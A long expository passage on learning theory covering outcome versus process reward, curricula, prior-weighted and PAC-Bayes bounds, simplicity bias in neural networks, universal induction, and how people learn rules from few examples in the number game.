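Chen and colleagues propose an optimistic algorithm. It looks for the step rewards and predictions of future reward that fit past episodes and give the highest predicted return, then tries the corresponding policy. If the prediction was too high, the new episodes reveal the error. The algorithm has to fit the rewards and predictions together, because a learner that settles the rewards first can get stuck collecting episodes that teach it nothing new. Its bound on the number of episodes is only about a factor of H worse than the corresponding bound for process reward. The bound doesn't cover computation, however, and the optimisation is generally hard to carry out. Chen and colleagues give a simpler version for tasks in which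 each action has a predictable effect.

### When the total hides the steps

None of this helps with the original lock, because "all 20 digits are right" is not a sum of points for separate digits. It can be made into a sum if the situation includes every digit entered so far, since the last step can then give a reward of 1 when all 20 are right. But the last step then has 2^20 situation–action pairs, each of which some policy reaches with certainty. Coverability is therefore 1,048,576, and the bound is no better than guessing.

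Ren and Xie proved that if a reward requires all H steps to succeed, any algorithm that learns from stored episodes may need on the order of 2^H of them. This holds even when every action has a predictable effect and the step-level coverage ratio is at most 2. For 20 steps, their bound is 2^18 = 262,144 episodes to get within 1/8 of the best success rate.

They explain the difference between summed and all-or-nothing rewards by how well the outcome preserves differences in the step rewards. For each pair of candidate reward rules, they divide the average squared difference in step rewards by the average squared difference in outcomes, then take the largest ratio over all pairs. For random attempts at the lock, with one candidate rule per code, this ratio is 1 if the outcome is the number of correct digits. If the outcome is only whether the lock opens, the ratio is about 10.5 million, because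 two codes that differ in every digit give different outcomes on only two of the 1,048,576 possible attempts.

A learner that can make its own attempts faces the same difficulty. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) considers a learner that draws whole sequences from a starting model and gets one verdict on each. In the worst case, the number of verdicts it needs is proportional to how many times more likely a sequence is under the ideal model than under the starting model. The proof uses uniformly random binary strings, as on the lock. A learner that starts from a pretrained model that already favours good sequences would need fewer verdicts.

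Learning from outcome reward can take far more episodes than learning from process reward, even when the sequence has only two steps. Chen and colleagues constructed one such task, in which the learner knows in advance where each action leads and the rewards follow a formula with d unknown numbers. If the learner sees the reward for each step, about d²/ε² episodes are enough to get within ε of the best policy. If it sees only the total, any algorithm that gets within 0.1 of the best policy with probability at least 3/4 needs on the order of e^(cd) episodes, where c is a positive constant.

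The total reward can hide information that the step rewards reveal. If one step gives a reward of 0.5 + x and the next gives 0.5 − x, the total is 1 whatever x is. In the two-step task, learning from the total is as hard as a known problem in which the reward is constant until an action points almost exactly in a hidden direction in d-dimensional space. When d is large, most directions are nearly at right angles to the hidden one, so almost all actions give the same reward. This doesn't contradict the positive result, because coverability in this task must grow exponentially with d. Step rewards let the learner avoid this difficulty by exploiting the shape of the reward formula.

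### Rare success and late reward

Vastola and Rajan separated the effects of rare reward and delayed reward in a model simple enough to solve mathematically. An agent makes M moves in a space of D dimensions and earns a large reward only if it finishes near a target. It learns by adjusting its policy towards actions that led to reward. If it usually finishes far from the target, it gets almost no reward to learn from, and learning time grows exponentially with the square of the initial distance. By their formula, an agent that starts six target-widths away takes roughly 100,000 times as long to learn as one that starts three away. Learning time also grows exponentially with D.

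Delaying reward until the end of a sequence adds a second phase of learning, but the added time does not grow with M. The main reward depends only on where the agent finishes, so the agent first learns to reach the target. It then learns to straighten its path, because the model includes a small penalty for effort. This second phase is short compared with the first and does not slow exponentially as the number of moves increases.

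The lock differs because each extra digit doubles the number of codes, making success rarer as well as later. Vastola and Rajan keep the initial spread of finishing points the same as they add moves, and many paths lead to the same point, so a longer episode is no less likely to succeed. A lock can also work this way. If it opens to any 20-digit entry with exactly ten 1s, 184,756 entries will open it, and a learner that enters digits at random needs fewer than six attempts on average, although the verdict comes just as late as before. Adding a digit to the original code is more like adding a dimension to the agent's space than adding a move.

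The model leaves out much of what makes delayed reward difficult in other settings. The agent's moves don't affect what it observes later, and each move has its own separate parameters, which Vastola and Rajan call unrealistic but necessary for the mathematics. The model does show that delay need not cause an exponential slowdown. Delay does cause one in Chen and colleagues' two-step task, because useful feedback becomes rare once the learner cannot see the rewards for individual steps.

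*The RL Perceptron* (Patel, Lee and colleagues, 2023) analyses a learner for which reward becomes rarer as the sequence gets longer. The learner is a perceptron, a very simple neural network that chooses between two answers according to whether a weighted sum of its inputs is positive. It makes T decisions per episode and receives a reward only if all of them match those of a second perceptron with hidden weights. If P is the probability that one decision is right, the average update towards the hidden weights is proportional to P^(T−1), among other factors. With T = 12, this factor is 1/2,048 when P = 1/2 and about 0.31 when P = 0.9. The learner therefore spends a long time on a plateau before improving rapidly, and the plateau lengthens as T increases. Improvement accelerates because the same weights make all 12 decisions, so better weights make every decision more likely to be right.

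A more lenient reward shortens the plateau because learners are more likely to earn it by chance. With 13 random decisions, the chance of getting all of them right is 1 in 8,192, but the chance of getting at least ten right is 378 in 8,192, nearly 5 per cent. Patel and colleagues found that learners with a lenient criterion improve sooner but end up less accurate, because some of the decisions they are rewarded for are wrong. The same thing happened in a modified version of the video game Bossfight, where an agent with four lives learned faster than an agent with one life but eventually played worse. Penalties for failure also sped up early learning, but large ones could trap the learner at poor performance.

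Sequence length also has a steep effect on methods that developers use to train language models. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model had to produce a sequence from a two-symbol vocabulary and earned a reward only if the whole sequence was right. Two widely used methods, PPO and GRPO, made progress on shorter sequences but got much worse as the length rose from 7 to 10. In one version, GRPO trained on batches of 100 prompts with eight attempts at each. Random guessing would get about six of those 800 attempts right at length 7, and fewer than one on average at length 10.

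### Starting with shorter sequences

A curriculum, which starts with easy versions of a task and gradually makes them harder, can keep success from becoming rare. Suppose the lock first gives a reward for the first digit alone, then for the first two together, and so on. Each stage takes at most two attempts, so the learner finds the whole code in at most 40. *Provable Benefit of Curriculum in Transformer Tree-Reasoning Post-Training* (2025) contains a general theorem of this kind for a series of K tasks of increasing difficulty. Learning the last task directly takes more work by a factor exponential in K, and learning the tasks in order avoids that factor.

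Vastola and Rajan's agent benefits in a similar way if it explores widely at first and less as it gets closer. Its learning time then grows with the cube of the initial distance, so starting six target-widths away instead of three makes learning take about seven times as long, rather than 100,000 times. Learning time still grows exponentially with D. For the perceptron, Patel and colleagues calculated that the best schedule steadily lengthens the episodes as the learner improves.

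A curriculum needs a way to check answers to the easier versions of a task. Rewarding the first digit of the lock's code requires knowing that digit, so a curriculum for the lock is process reward delivered in stages. In other tasks, easier versions are readily available. In *h1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) joined school mathematics problems into chains in which each problem uses the previous answer, and rewarded a 3-billion-parameter language model only for the final answer. Every shorter chain also has a final answer, which a program can check in the same way.

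Before this training, the model solved single problems 83 per cent of the time. If its errors had been independent, it would have solved about 39 per cent of five-problem chains, but it solved only 3.6 per cent. Motwani and colleagues suggest that long chains also require skills beyond solving each problem, such as keeping track of intermediate results. Training only on five-problem chains brought no improvement on long chains, because too few attempts succeeded. Training on chains of one problem, then two, and so on up to five raised the success rate on five-problem chains to 9.8 per cent. Each stage made reward less sparse in the next. After training on chains of up to three problems, the model solved 15.6 per cent of four-problem chains, up from 6.7 per cent, although it had not yet trained on any chains of that length.

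## Does the size of the space matter, or how its members are weighted?

The bound for a finite set of candidates treats them all alike, so only their number matters. A learner with a prior can use a different bound, which replaces the number of candidates with the prior probability of the true one. The learner then needs very little extra feedback in a huge space if the prior favours the right part of it, though a poor prior can increase the feedback needed as much as a huge space would.

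### Dividing the risk unequally

The original derivation allows a total chance of failure δ and in effect gives each of the |H| candidates an equal share, δ/|H|. Let P(h) instead be the prior probability of candidate h, fixed before the first trial, and let the share of h be δ × P(h). A candidate with an error rate above ε fits m random examples with probability less than e^(−εm). That is within its share when

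m ≥ (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

The prior probabilities add up to 1, so the shares add up to δ. Therefore, with probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate that satisfies this inequality and fits all the examples has an error rate of at most ε. If the learner returns the candidate with the highest prior probability among those that fit, P(h) can be the prior probability of the true rule, because the returned candidate's is at least as high. When all candidates are equally probable, 1/P(h) equals |H| and the formula reduces to the earlier one.

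Suppose the learner on the switch panel allows all 2^(2^20) rules but divides half of its prior equally among the 1,140 parity rules. Each parity rule then has prior probability 1/2,280, and for ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05 the bound is 108 examples. The bound was 101 when the space contained only parity rules, so adding all the other rules raises it by seven.

In return, the learner can now learn rules that are not parities. How quickly it learns them depends on how it distributes the other half of the prior. If it spreads that half equally over all the rules, the majority of three switches gets a probability of about 2^(−1,048,577), and the learner needs about 7.3 million examples to learn it. If it instead reserves a quarter of the prior for rules that depend on at most three switches, of which there are no more than 291,840, it needs at most 170 examples to learn the majority rule.

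The size of the space does not matter because at most 1/P(h) candidates can have a prior probability of P(h) or more, where h is the true rule. Only those candidates can tie with or outrank the true rule, however many others there are.

The same formula shows how much a poor prior can hurt. If the light follows a parity rule but the learner considers parity rules no more likely than any others, the bound is 7.3 million examples, the same as for a learner that knows nothing. Milder mistakes matter much less. The learner that suspected the electrician of wiring neighbouring switches together needs 66 examples if it is right and 108 if it is wrong, compared with 101 for a learner with no opinion.

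A prior matters much more when each verdict eliminates only one candidate. If a learner has to name the three switches and guesses triples in order of prior probability, it finds the right one after at most 1/P(h) guesses, where P(h) is that triple's prior probability. With the electrician prior, it finds a neighbouring triple within 18 guesses but may need more than a thousand to find a scattered one. Halving the right triple's prior probability can therefore double the number of guesses.

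### Priors as descriptions

A prior can also be read as a code that gives each candidate its own string of bits, with no string being the beginning of another. Such a code can give candidate h a string of log2(1/P(h)) bits, rounded up. Conversely, any such code defines a prior in which a candidate with an L-bit string gets weight 2^(−L).

The half-and-half prior on the panel corresponds to a code whose first bit shows whether the rule is a parity. If it is, 11 more bits name the three switches. If not, 1,048,576 more bits list the state of the light for every arrangement. The bound is still about seven examples per bit, but it now depends on the length of the rule's own description instead of the length needed to name an arbitrary member of the space.

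Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, gives a version for candidates that make some mistakes on the n examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate satisfies

true error rate ≤ error rate on the examples + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

The learner needs 537 examples to keep the second term below 0.1 for a parity rule with a prior of 1/2,280, about five times as many as when it can require a perfect fit.

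The Kolmogorov complexity of a rule is the length of the shortest program that produces it in some fixed programming language. No algorithm can calculate this length in general, but the size of any compressed file that reproduces the rule is an upper limit. Wilson's method is to train a neural network, measure its error on the training data, compress it, and put the file size into the bound. A network with 1,000 weights of 16 bits each takes up 16,000 bits, so with 50,000 examples its true error rate is at most 33 percentage points above its training error. If the same network compresses to 1,600 bits, the gap is at most 11 points. Wilson cites a 2022 result of this type for a network with millions of weights. It guarantees, with 95 per cent confidence, an error rate below 16.6 per cent on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes.

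### PAC-Bayes

In 1999 the computer scientist David McAllester extended the weighted bound to learners that spread their bets. Such a learner doesn't settle on one candidate but ends up with a probability distribution Q over many, and draws one from Q whenever it has to make a prediction. In place of ln(1/P(h)), the bound then contains the Kullback–Leibler divergence

KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(h) ln(Q(h)/P(h)),

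which measures how far the learner has moved from its prior. In a common form of this PAC-Bayes bound, the average error rate under Q exceeds the average error rate on the examples by at most √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / 2n).

If Q puts all its probability on one candidate h, the divergence is ln(1/P(h)) and the bound is nearly the same as before. If Q spreads its probability over many candidates that work equally well, the divergence is smaller. For example, if the last 6 of the 16 bits in each of the network's 1,000 weights don't affect how well it predicts, the learner can set those 6,000 bits at random, so its result takes 10,000 bits to specify instead of 16,000. Researchers call such solutions flat because small changes to the weights hardly change the error.

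How the members of a space are weighted can also change how fast a learner improves. In *Sparse Priors for Efficient Distribution Learning*, Goyal and Póczos (2026) consider a learner that tries to reproduce the distribution its examples come from, as an image generator does. Worst-case theory assumes only that the distribution is smooth. Under optimistic assumptions about photographs, it implies that cutting the error to a tenth takes more than 10^11 times as many examples. Goyal and Póczos proved that if the prior concentrates on well-separated clusters of distributions, a hundred times as many examples are enough for the same reduction, apart from logarithmic factors. However, the learner must already know this prior, and Goyal and Póczos leave open how to find it.

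### Networks that can fit random labels

The question of size is especially pressing for neural networks. In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues replaced the labels in a standard image set with random ones and trained ordinary image-recognition networks on the result. Sterkenburg and colleagues recount that the networks fitted the random labels almost perfectly. When trained on the real labels, the same networks fitted the training images and also did well on new ones.

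A bound based on the size of the space can't explain why the networks do well on new images. A set of functions that can match any labelling of the training images has a VC dimension at least as large as the number of images, so the bound guarantees nothing. Training did reach functions that fitted the random labels, so the explanation can't be that it reaches only a small part of the space. When Zhang and colleagues switched off the usual techniques for discouraging complicated solutions, the networks still did well on new images, though slightly less so.

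The weighted bound can distinguish a function that fits real labels from one that fits random labels because it gives each function its own guarantee. Random labels for 50,000 images in ten classes take about 166,000 bits to describe, and a function that fits them can't, on average, have a shorter description. Wilson's formula then puts its error rate at no more than 107 per cent, which guarantees nothing because an error rate can't exceed 100 per cent. A function that fits the real labels may have a much shorter description, and the bound can then be informative.

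Wilson argues that networks succeed because they combine a very flexible space with a soft inductive bias, his name for a preference bias. He reproduces the puzzle with an ordinary polynomial, a weighted sum of powers of x. The fitting procedure penalises the weights, more heavily for higher powers, so the polynomial uses high powers only if the data require them. With this penalty, a polynomial of order 150 fits simple data with a simple curve but can also pass through every point of pure noise. Wilson also fitted polynomials to varying amounts of data from three problems of differing complexity. In every case, a penalised polynomial of order 15 did at least as well as both an unpenalised one and a polynomial of order 2.

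The polynomial shows that a learner can have the capacity to memorise noise and still generalise, but Wilson gave it the preference by adding a penalty. Nobody deliberately adds such a penalty to an ordinary network, so its preference must have another source, possibly the number of weight settings that produce each function. Wilson cites experiments in which researchers drew weights at random until a network fitted the training data. These networks generalised about as well as trained ones, which suggests that, among the settings that fit the data, those that generalise greatly outnumber those that don't.

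This could also explain why enlarging a network often helps. As the number of weights grows, the error on new data may fall, rise until the network can just fit all its training data, and then fall again, a pattern called double descent. Wilson attributes the second fall to flat solutions, which make up a growing share of the many weight settings that fit perfectly beyond that point. Flat solutions take fewer bits to specify, so a larger space can come with a stronger preference for simple functions. Wilson says it is still an open question why this happens in deep networks.

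### Varying the bias and the size separately

Mingard and colleagues tested the explanation by changing the strength of the preference for simple functions in networks that learned rules on seven binary inputs. The networks had ten layers of 40 neurons, enough to compute any of the 2^128 possible functions. The researchers estimated the prior by drawing 100 million random weight settings from a bell curve and recording which function each one computed. They measured a function's complexity, K, as roughly the length of its list of 128 answers after compression. Widening the bell curve from a standard deviation of 1 to 8 weakened the preference for simple functions without changing the set of possible functions.

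The number of functions doubles with each additional bit of complexity, so complex functions vastly outnumber simple ones. In the network with narrowly spread weights, the probability of each function roughly halves with each additional bit. The two effects cancel, so a random setting is about as likely to give a simple function as a complex one. With widely spread weights, the simplest functions are still about 10^25 times as probable as the average function, but complex functions are so numerous that a random setting almost always gives one, and training doesn't overcome the difference. Even a function favoured by this factor has a prior probability of only about 3 × 10^(−14), so the weighted bound guarantees only that its error rate after fitting 64 examples is at most 53 per cent, which is no better than guessing.

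Mingard and colleagues then varied the size of the space by discarding every function more complex than a chosen limit. They trained the learners on 100 of the 128 arrangements. If the limit was below the target's complexity, the learners typically couldn't fit the data. All of them did best when the limit equalled the target's complexity. As the limit rose further, the error of a learner that gave equal weight to every function that fitted the data, and picked one at random, grew steadily in line with the unweighted bound, but the error of the network strongly biased toward simple functions hardly changed.

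Both kinds of network did badly on very complex targets, and neither would beat the random learner on average across all possible targets. In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, the preprint of the same study, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) also checked how much the training method contributes to the bias. They multiplied the prior by the chance that a function of each complexity would fit the training data. The result closely matched the complexities of the functions that 1,000 trained networks found, so most of the bias in this small system was present before training.

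Evidence from realistic data is less direct, because the calculation that worked for seven switches is infeasible for images. The preprint reports that widening the initial weights also made networks worse at recognising handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, and that the difference shrank when the researchers corrupted a quarter or half of the digit labels. Mingard and colleagues also describe simplicity as only one of many biases that networks probably have.

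### Is simplicity an explanation?

Sterkenburg and colleagues object that the word "simple" hides an assumption in this account. In the classical theory, a simple class is one that can't fit arbitrary data, and a theorem connects that property to small differences between training error and true error. The theorem holds whatever the members of the class are like, so a class of 1,140 long, convoluted rules has the same guarantee as the 1,140 parity rules. The newer explanations instead appeal to a preference for individual functions that are simple, and Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that connects the simplicity of an individual function to good predictions without a further assumption about the problem.

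Description length depends on the language. A parity rule is short in a language with a word for "odd" and can be much longer in one without it. A programmer could also design a language in which some arbitrary list of 1,048,576 answers has a one-bit name. The weighted bound is valid for the priors that come from all of these languages, so it can't be used to choose among them. Sterkenburg and colleagues accept that compression bounds give real guarantees for large networks, but point out that the guarantees are strong only if the functions that fit the data have short descriptions in the chosen language.

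This criticism doesn't undermine the guarantee. If someone fixes a code in advance, and a trained network fits 50,000 examples and compresses to a small file with it, the network's error rate on new examples from the same source is very probably low. But the guarantee doesn't explain why a network with a short description should fit photographs of cats and ships. Sterkenburg and colleagues consider three possible answers. The world may be simple, people may collect and organise data in ways that leave simple patterns in them, or particular fields such as image recognition may have their own regularities that networks are suited to exploit. They find the first answer too sweeping to explain much and don't endorse either of the others.

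A preference for simplicity can also be harmful. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that if engineers have failed to solve a problem for decades, an easy solution probably relies on a shortcut, some superficial feature of the training data, and will fail elsewhere. The paper therefore uses a small network to detect shortcuts. If the network does well on a supposedly hard problem, the data probably contain one. Such failures don't contradict the weighted bound, which covers only new cases from the same source as the examples.

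### No free lunch

The unbiased learner on the panel, for which every unseen arrangement is equally likely to be "on" or "off", is a special case of the no-free-lunch theorem. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) prove a general version by counting in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*. Suppose a function gives one of k outputs for each of n inputs, and a learner has seen the outputs for m of those inputs. Then k^(n−m) functions fit what the learner has seen, and at any unseen input, each of the k outputs occurs in 1/k of them. Averaged over all functions, no prediction method does better than chance on unseen inputs.

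Their example has 19 inputs and 19 outputs, both numbered from 0 to 18. The learner sees that 4 gives 4, 8 gives 8 and 11 gives 11, and has to predict the output for 0. About 288 quintillion functions fit these three pairs. Most people would guess f(x) = x, which gives 0, but x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9, with arithmetic that wraps round at 19, also fits and gives 9.

The number of candidates in a class doesn't determine which candidates to prefer. The straight-line rules a₁x + a₀ form a class of 361 functions that includes f(x) = x, and the rules x³ − 4x² + a₁x + a₀ form a class of the same size that includes the cubic. Both classes protect equally well against overfitting, so counting gives no reason to favour the straight lines, and each class does badly if the true function lies in the other. The bounds require the learner to fix its class or prior before seeing the data. The second class's leading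 terms were chosen here to suit the data, but a learner could have fixed either class beforehand.

Past experience doesn't remove the problem entirely. Ebtekar and colleagues apply the same count to a series of problems. If every sequence of functions is equally likely, knowing all the earlier functions doesn't help predict the next one. They make the same argument about evolution with an imaginary population in which each creature computes one function and survives each day if it gives the right output. If the population starts with all functions in equal numbers, creatures that survive three days are no more likely than chance to survive the fourth.

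The theorem assumes that all functions are equally likely, so it doesn't rule out success when they are not. A learner can learn a bias from experience if its tasks are related. In *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*, Baxter (2011) analyses a learner that draws many tasks from one environment and looks for a hypothesis space that works for all of them. Under certain restrictions on the available spaces, a space that does well on enough training tasks also does well on new tasks from the same environment. Assuming that future tasks come from that environment is itself a bias, but a much weaker one than knowing the right rules in advance.

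The theorem is also compatible with guarantees that compare a learner with a set of alternatives, such as the classical bounds. Whatever the data are like, these bounds guarantee a result close to that of the best candidate in the class, but that candidate may itself be poor.

### Weighting every program

Universal induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s, extends this comparative approach to every possible computer program. It gives a program of L bits a prior weight of about 2^(−L), then averages the programs' predictions, weighting each program by its prior and by how well it has predicted so far.

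Let wᵢ be the prior weight of program i in such a mixture. The mixture gives any sequence of observations at least wᵢ times the probability that program i gives it. If the loss is log2(1/probability), the mixture's total loss therefore exceeds that of program i by at most log2(1/wᵢ) bits, however long the sequence. On the panel, a parity rule with a weight of 1/2,280 predicts perfectly, so the mixture loses at most 11.2 bits in total. If the mixture always predicts the more probable answer, each mistake adds at least one bit of loss, so it makes at most 11 mistakes, even if an opponent chooses the arrangements.

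Solomonoff's full predictor is impossible to compute, because no algorithm can determine in general which programs will ever produce an output. It also depends on the programming language, a problem Ebtekar and colleagues try to solve by giving the predictor access to everything the learner already knows or can look up. They call this the information vantage point. A program is short if the learner can specify it briefly from there. The text of *Hamlet* is long if someone has to type it out, but a learner with an internet connection can specify it with a short download command.

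They proved that another predictor can beat this one substantially only to the extent that its code contains information about the data that the vantage point lacks, and that no short program, even a randomised one, can reliably create such information. For example, a predictor containing next year's sporting results would win, but nobody can write one this year.

This replaces an appeal to simplicity with a theorem and doesn't assume that the world is simple. But the theorem shows only that no accessible method would do much better, as Ebtekar and colleagues acknowledge. It doesn't show that the predictions will be accurate, so it leaves open why real data are predictable. It also ignores how much computation is needed, which no practical learner can do.

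The evidence that neural networks approximate universal induction is so far only suggestive. Ebtekar and colleagues cite a proof that a disproportionate share of a wide network's weight settings compute functions that a much narrower network could compute. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) links the size of the smallest weights a network needs for a task to the length of the shortest program for that task, and cites a similar result for the size of the smallest circuit. These results describe which functions a network can represent easily. Ebtekar and colleagues note that it isn't yet clear whether practical training methods minimise the relevant measure of weight size, or whether the preference extends to all short programs.

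### Measuring how much bias a task needs

Boopathy, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Exact Computation of Inductive Bias*, measure the bias a task requires as

I = −log(probability that a random candidate has an error rate of at most ε).

With base-2 logarithms, I is in bits. A task needs 10 bits if about one candidate in a thousand is good enough. The candidates can come from the whole hypothesis space or only from the part that fits the training data. In the second case, I is the bias the learner needs in addition to the data.

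On the panel, only one of the 1,140 parity rules has an error rate below 10 per cent, since the others are wrong half the time. The task therefore requires 10.15 bits of bias within that space. With the same target, it requires about 557,000 bits among all 2^(2^20) rules. The amount of bias required thus always depends on the space, and choosing a smaller space is one way to supply it.

Data can supply it too. After ten random trials, about two parity rules still fit on average, so the learner needs only about one more bit. *Model-agnostic Measure of Generalization Difficulty* (2023) describes this trade-off and presents its measure as the counterpart of sample complexity for a fixed amount of data. The unbiased learner in the seven-input experiment had seen 64 answers. It would need about 38 bits to get at least 90 per cent of the other 64 right, because fewer than one in 10^11 of the functions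 that fitted the answers it had seen were that accurate.

Such small probabilities are impossible to measure by sampling. Boopathy and colleagues instead draw a manageable number of candidates that fit the training data, record their test errors, fit a curve from the chi-squared family to those errors, and use its tail to estimate the probability of a very low error. The choice of curve is derived from models that are linear in their parameters, so for other models the estimate relies on extrapolating into a region that may contain no samples. With this method they found that tasks with higher-dimensional inputs need more bias, and that neural networks provide far more of it than other flexible models do.

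Measuring the bias in bits doesn't show what it favours. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (Rudoler, Tan and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for estimating what it favours from how training changes the weights. If training only reduced the error, each step would follow the direction in which the error falls fastest. When the steps deviate from that direction, the method looks for a penalty on the weights that would account for the difference. It recovered penalties that the researchers had added, and found the preference for small weights that theory predicts when training stops early. The method can detect only penalties that a researcher thinks to include in the search, and a close match doesn't prove that it has found the right one.

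## How do people learn a rule from a few examples?

People often settle on a rule after three or four examples, far fewer than the general bounds call for. Psychologists study this with the number game, in which a computer program accepts some of the whole numbers from 1 to 100 and rejects the rest. The player sees a few accepted numbers and judges which others the program would accept. Tenenbaum (1999), in *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*, showed eight people the numbers 16, 8, 2 and 64. They rated nearly every test number as almost certain to be accepted if it was a power of two and almost certain to be rejected if it wasn't.

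Logic alone gives no reason to prefer "powers of two". All four examples are also even and under 80, and 2^96 different sets of numbers contain them. A learner that discards a rule only when an example contradicts it would never reject "even numbers", however many powers of two it saw.

### The size principle

Tenenbaum's explanation uses Bayes' rule, which gives each candidate rule h a posterior probability, meaning its probability after the learner has seen the examples X:

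P(h|X) ∝ P(h) × P(X|h).

P(h) is the prior, and P(X|h) is the likelihood, the probability of seeing the examples X if h is the true rule. The symbol ∝ means that the learner scales the results so they add up to 1.

If the program picks its examples at random from the |h| numbers that fit its rule, each number has a probability of 1/|h|. The likelihood of n examples is therefore 1/|h|^n if they all fit the rule, and 0 otherwise. Tenenbaum calls the resulting advantage of smaller rules the size principle. There are six powers of two from 2 to 64 and fifty even numbers up to 100, so the single example 16 favours "powers of two" over "even numbers" by 50 to 6, or about 8 to 1. All four examples together favour it by (50/6)^4, or about 4,800 to 1. Spencer, Perone and colleagues quote the psychologists Xu and Tenenbaum, who describe the intuition as a "suspicious coincidence", because it would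 be surprising for every example to be a power of two if the rule were "even numbers".

The prior still matters. The set that contains only 2, 8, 16 and 64 is smaller than the set of powers of two, so its likelihood is about five times as high, but people ignore it because it seems an implausible rule to begin with. Tenenbaum's model leaves it out. The model includes only 5,083 of the 2^100 possible sets of numbers, of which 5,050 are intervals such as "16 to 23" and 33 are mathematical rules such as "multiples of ten". The mathematical rules share half the prior equally, so each gets about 150 times as much as the average interval.

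To judge a new number, the model adds up the posterior probabilities of all the rules it fits. After 16, 8, 2 and 64, one rule has nearly all the probability, and the predictions are close to 0 or 1. After 16, 23, 19 and 20, no simple mathematical rule fits. The interval from 16 to 23 contains eight numbers and the one from 15 to 24 contains ten, so the examples favour the first by only (10/8)^4, or 2.4 to 1. The probability is so spread over many intervals that the predictions fall off gradually with distance from the examples, as people's ratings did.

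The model accounted for 91 per cent of the variation in the average ratings. A version that left out the size of rules accounted for 74 per cent, because its predictions didn't sharpen as examples accumulated. A version that always used the smallest fitting rule accounted for 47 per cent, because its predictions were too certain after one example. Tenenbaum found the same pattern with made-up words. After one labelled photograph, people extended the word to similar things, but after three labelled photographs of dalmatians they limited it to dalmatians.

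The size of a rule, |h|, is the number of objects it covers, and it affects learning differently from the size of the hypothesis space, |H|. Suppose the player also considered 1,000 other rules that each accept fifty numbers, including the four examples, and gave each the same prior as "powers of two". The posterior probability of "powers of two" would be 83 per cent, and a fifth example would raise it to 98 per cent. Each example offsets an eightfold increase in the number of such rivals, so the number of examples needed again grows with the logarithm of the number of rules. Rivals of nearly the same size are much harder to rule out. In a task where the candidates were overlapping rectangles, Tenenbaum found that convergence on the tightest one took about 50 examples.

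### When the learner makes the guesses

The size principle doesn't apply if the player proposes the numbers. Suppose the player names 16, 8, 2 and 64 and hears "yes" each time. Those answers have a likelihood of 1 under both "powers of two" and "even numbers", so the odds between the two rules don't change. A learner rewarded for its own attempts is in the same position. Success shows that an attempt was acceptable, but not how many other attempts would have been.

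Failed guesses can supply the missing evidence. Forty-four of the numbers from 1 to 100 are even but not powers of two, and a "no" to any of them rules out "even numbers". A player who guesses at random picks one of them 44 per cent of the time. The player therefore needs to try numbers that fit only one of the two rules, whereas random examples from the program separate the rules without this effort.

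People take account of who chose the examples. The textbook chapter *Sampling assumptions* describes a 2007 experiment in which Xu and Tenenbaum taught children and adults the word "wug" using blue circles with lines in them. Learners were much more likely to limit the word to blue circles when a teacher picked the examples than when they picked the examples themselves. Lewis and Frank repeated this kind of experiment five times and found the same effect overall, but smaller. The result doesn't isolate the size principle, because a teacher may also choose examples to be helpful, and such examples are stronger evidence than random ones.

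### Testing rules without a complete list

A player who proposes numbers also has to decide which to try. As on the switch panel, the best choice splits the remaining rules in half, but finding it requires listing those rules, and people can usually keep only a few in mind. They tend to try numbers that fit the rule they currently favour, a habit called the positive test strategy. Psychologists have often treated this habit as an error because it looks like a search for confirmation.

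Navarro and Perfors (2011), in *Hypothesis Generation, Sparse Categories, and the Positive Test Strategy*, proved that the habit of testing items that fit the rule one has in mind is close to optimal if most rules accept fewer than half of the possible items. Suppose a player is trying to identify a rule about numbers, and 20 possible rules remain, each accepting a tenth of the numbers. A random number fits two of them on average, so the answer will usually be an uninformative "no". If the player has three rules in mind and picks a number that all three accept, it fits 4.7 of the 20 rules on average, which is closer to the ideal of ten. The answer also eliminates rules the player hasn't thought of yet, since any rule that comes to mind later must be consistent with it. As the player thinks of more of the remaining rules, the advantage shrinks and it becomes better to pick a number that splits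 them evenly.

The argument depends on rules being narrow, which is not logically necessary. For every set of K objects out of M, there is an opposite set containing the other M − K, so a learner that gave all sets equal weight would not prefer small ones. Navarro and Perfors derive the preference from the idea that members of a good category resemble one another more than they resemble outsiders. Average similarity varies more when it is taken over fewer pairs, so both the best and the worst categories tend to be small. For example, 2, 4 and 6 are unusually alike, while the other seven digits have less in common. The researchers confirmed the pattern in people's similarity ratings of digits, countries and family relationships. A learner that keeps only the best categories therefore has a small hypothesis space made up mainly of narrow rules.

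### Where the prior comes from

Tenenbaum listed his 5,083 rules by hand, but people can invent rules that nobody has listed. *A Rational Analysis of Rule-based Concept Learning* (Goodman, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2008) defines the space of rules with a grammar, a set of steps for building rules out of simpler ones. Each step has a probability, and these probabilities determine a prior for every rule the grammar can build, even though there are infinitely many.

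Suppose there are six features, such as red, round and large. With probability 2/3 the learner writes down one feature at random, and otherwise it builds two rules in the same way and joins them with "and" or "or". The rule "red" then has prior probability 1/9, "red and round" has 1/486, and "(red and round) or large" has 1/26,244. Each extra feature divides the probability by 54. In the weighted bound, this adds about 40 to the number of examples sufficient for an error rate of at most 10 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. Long rules start out less probable than short ones but remain possible. Goodman and colleagues also allow for occasional mislabelled examples, so one contradictory example makes a rule less probable without eliminating it.

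An experiment by Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins (1961) gives some support for such a prior. People learned to sort eight objects, which differed in shape, colour and size, into two groups of four. They found rules about a single feature easiest and the three-feature parity rule hardest. The number of candidates can't explain this difference, because all 70 ways of sorting the objects were equally available. Without a word for "odd", the parity rule takes a long description, so the order of difficulty suggests that people don't use such a word in this task.

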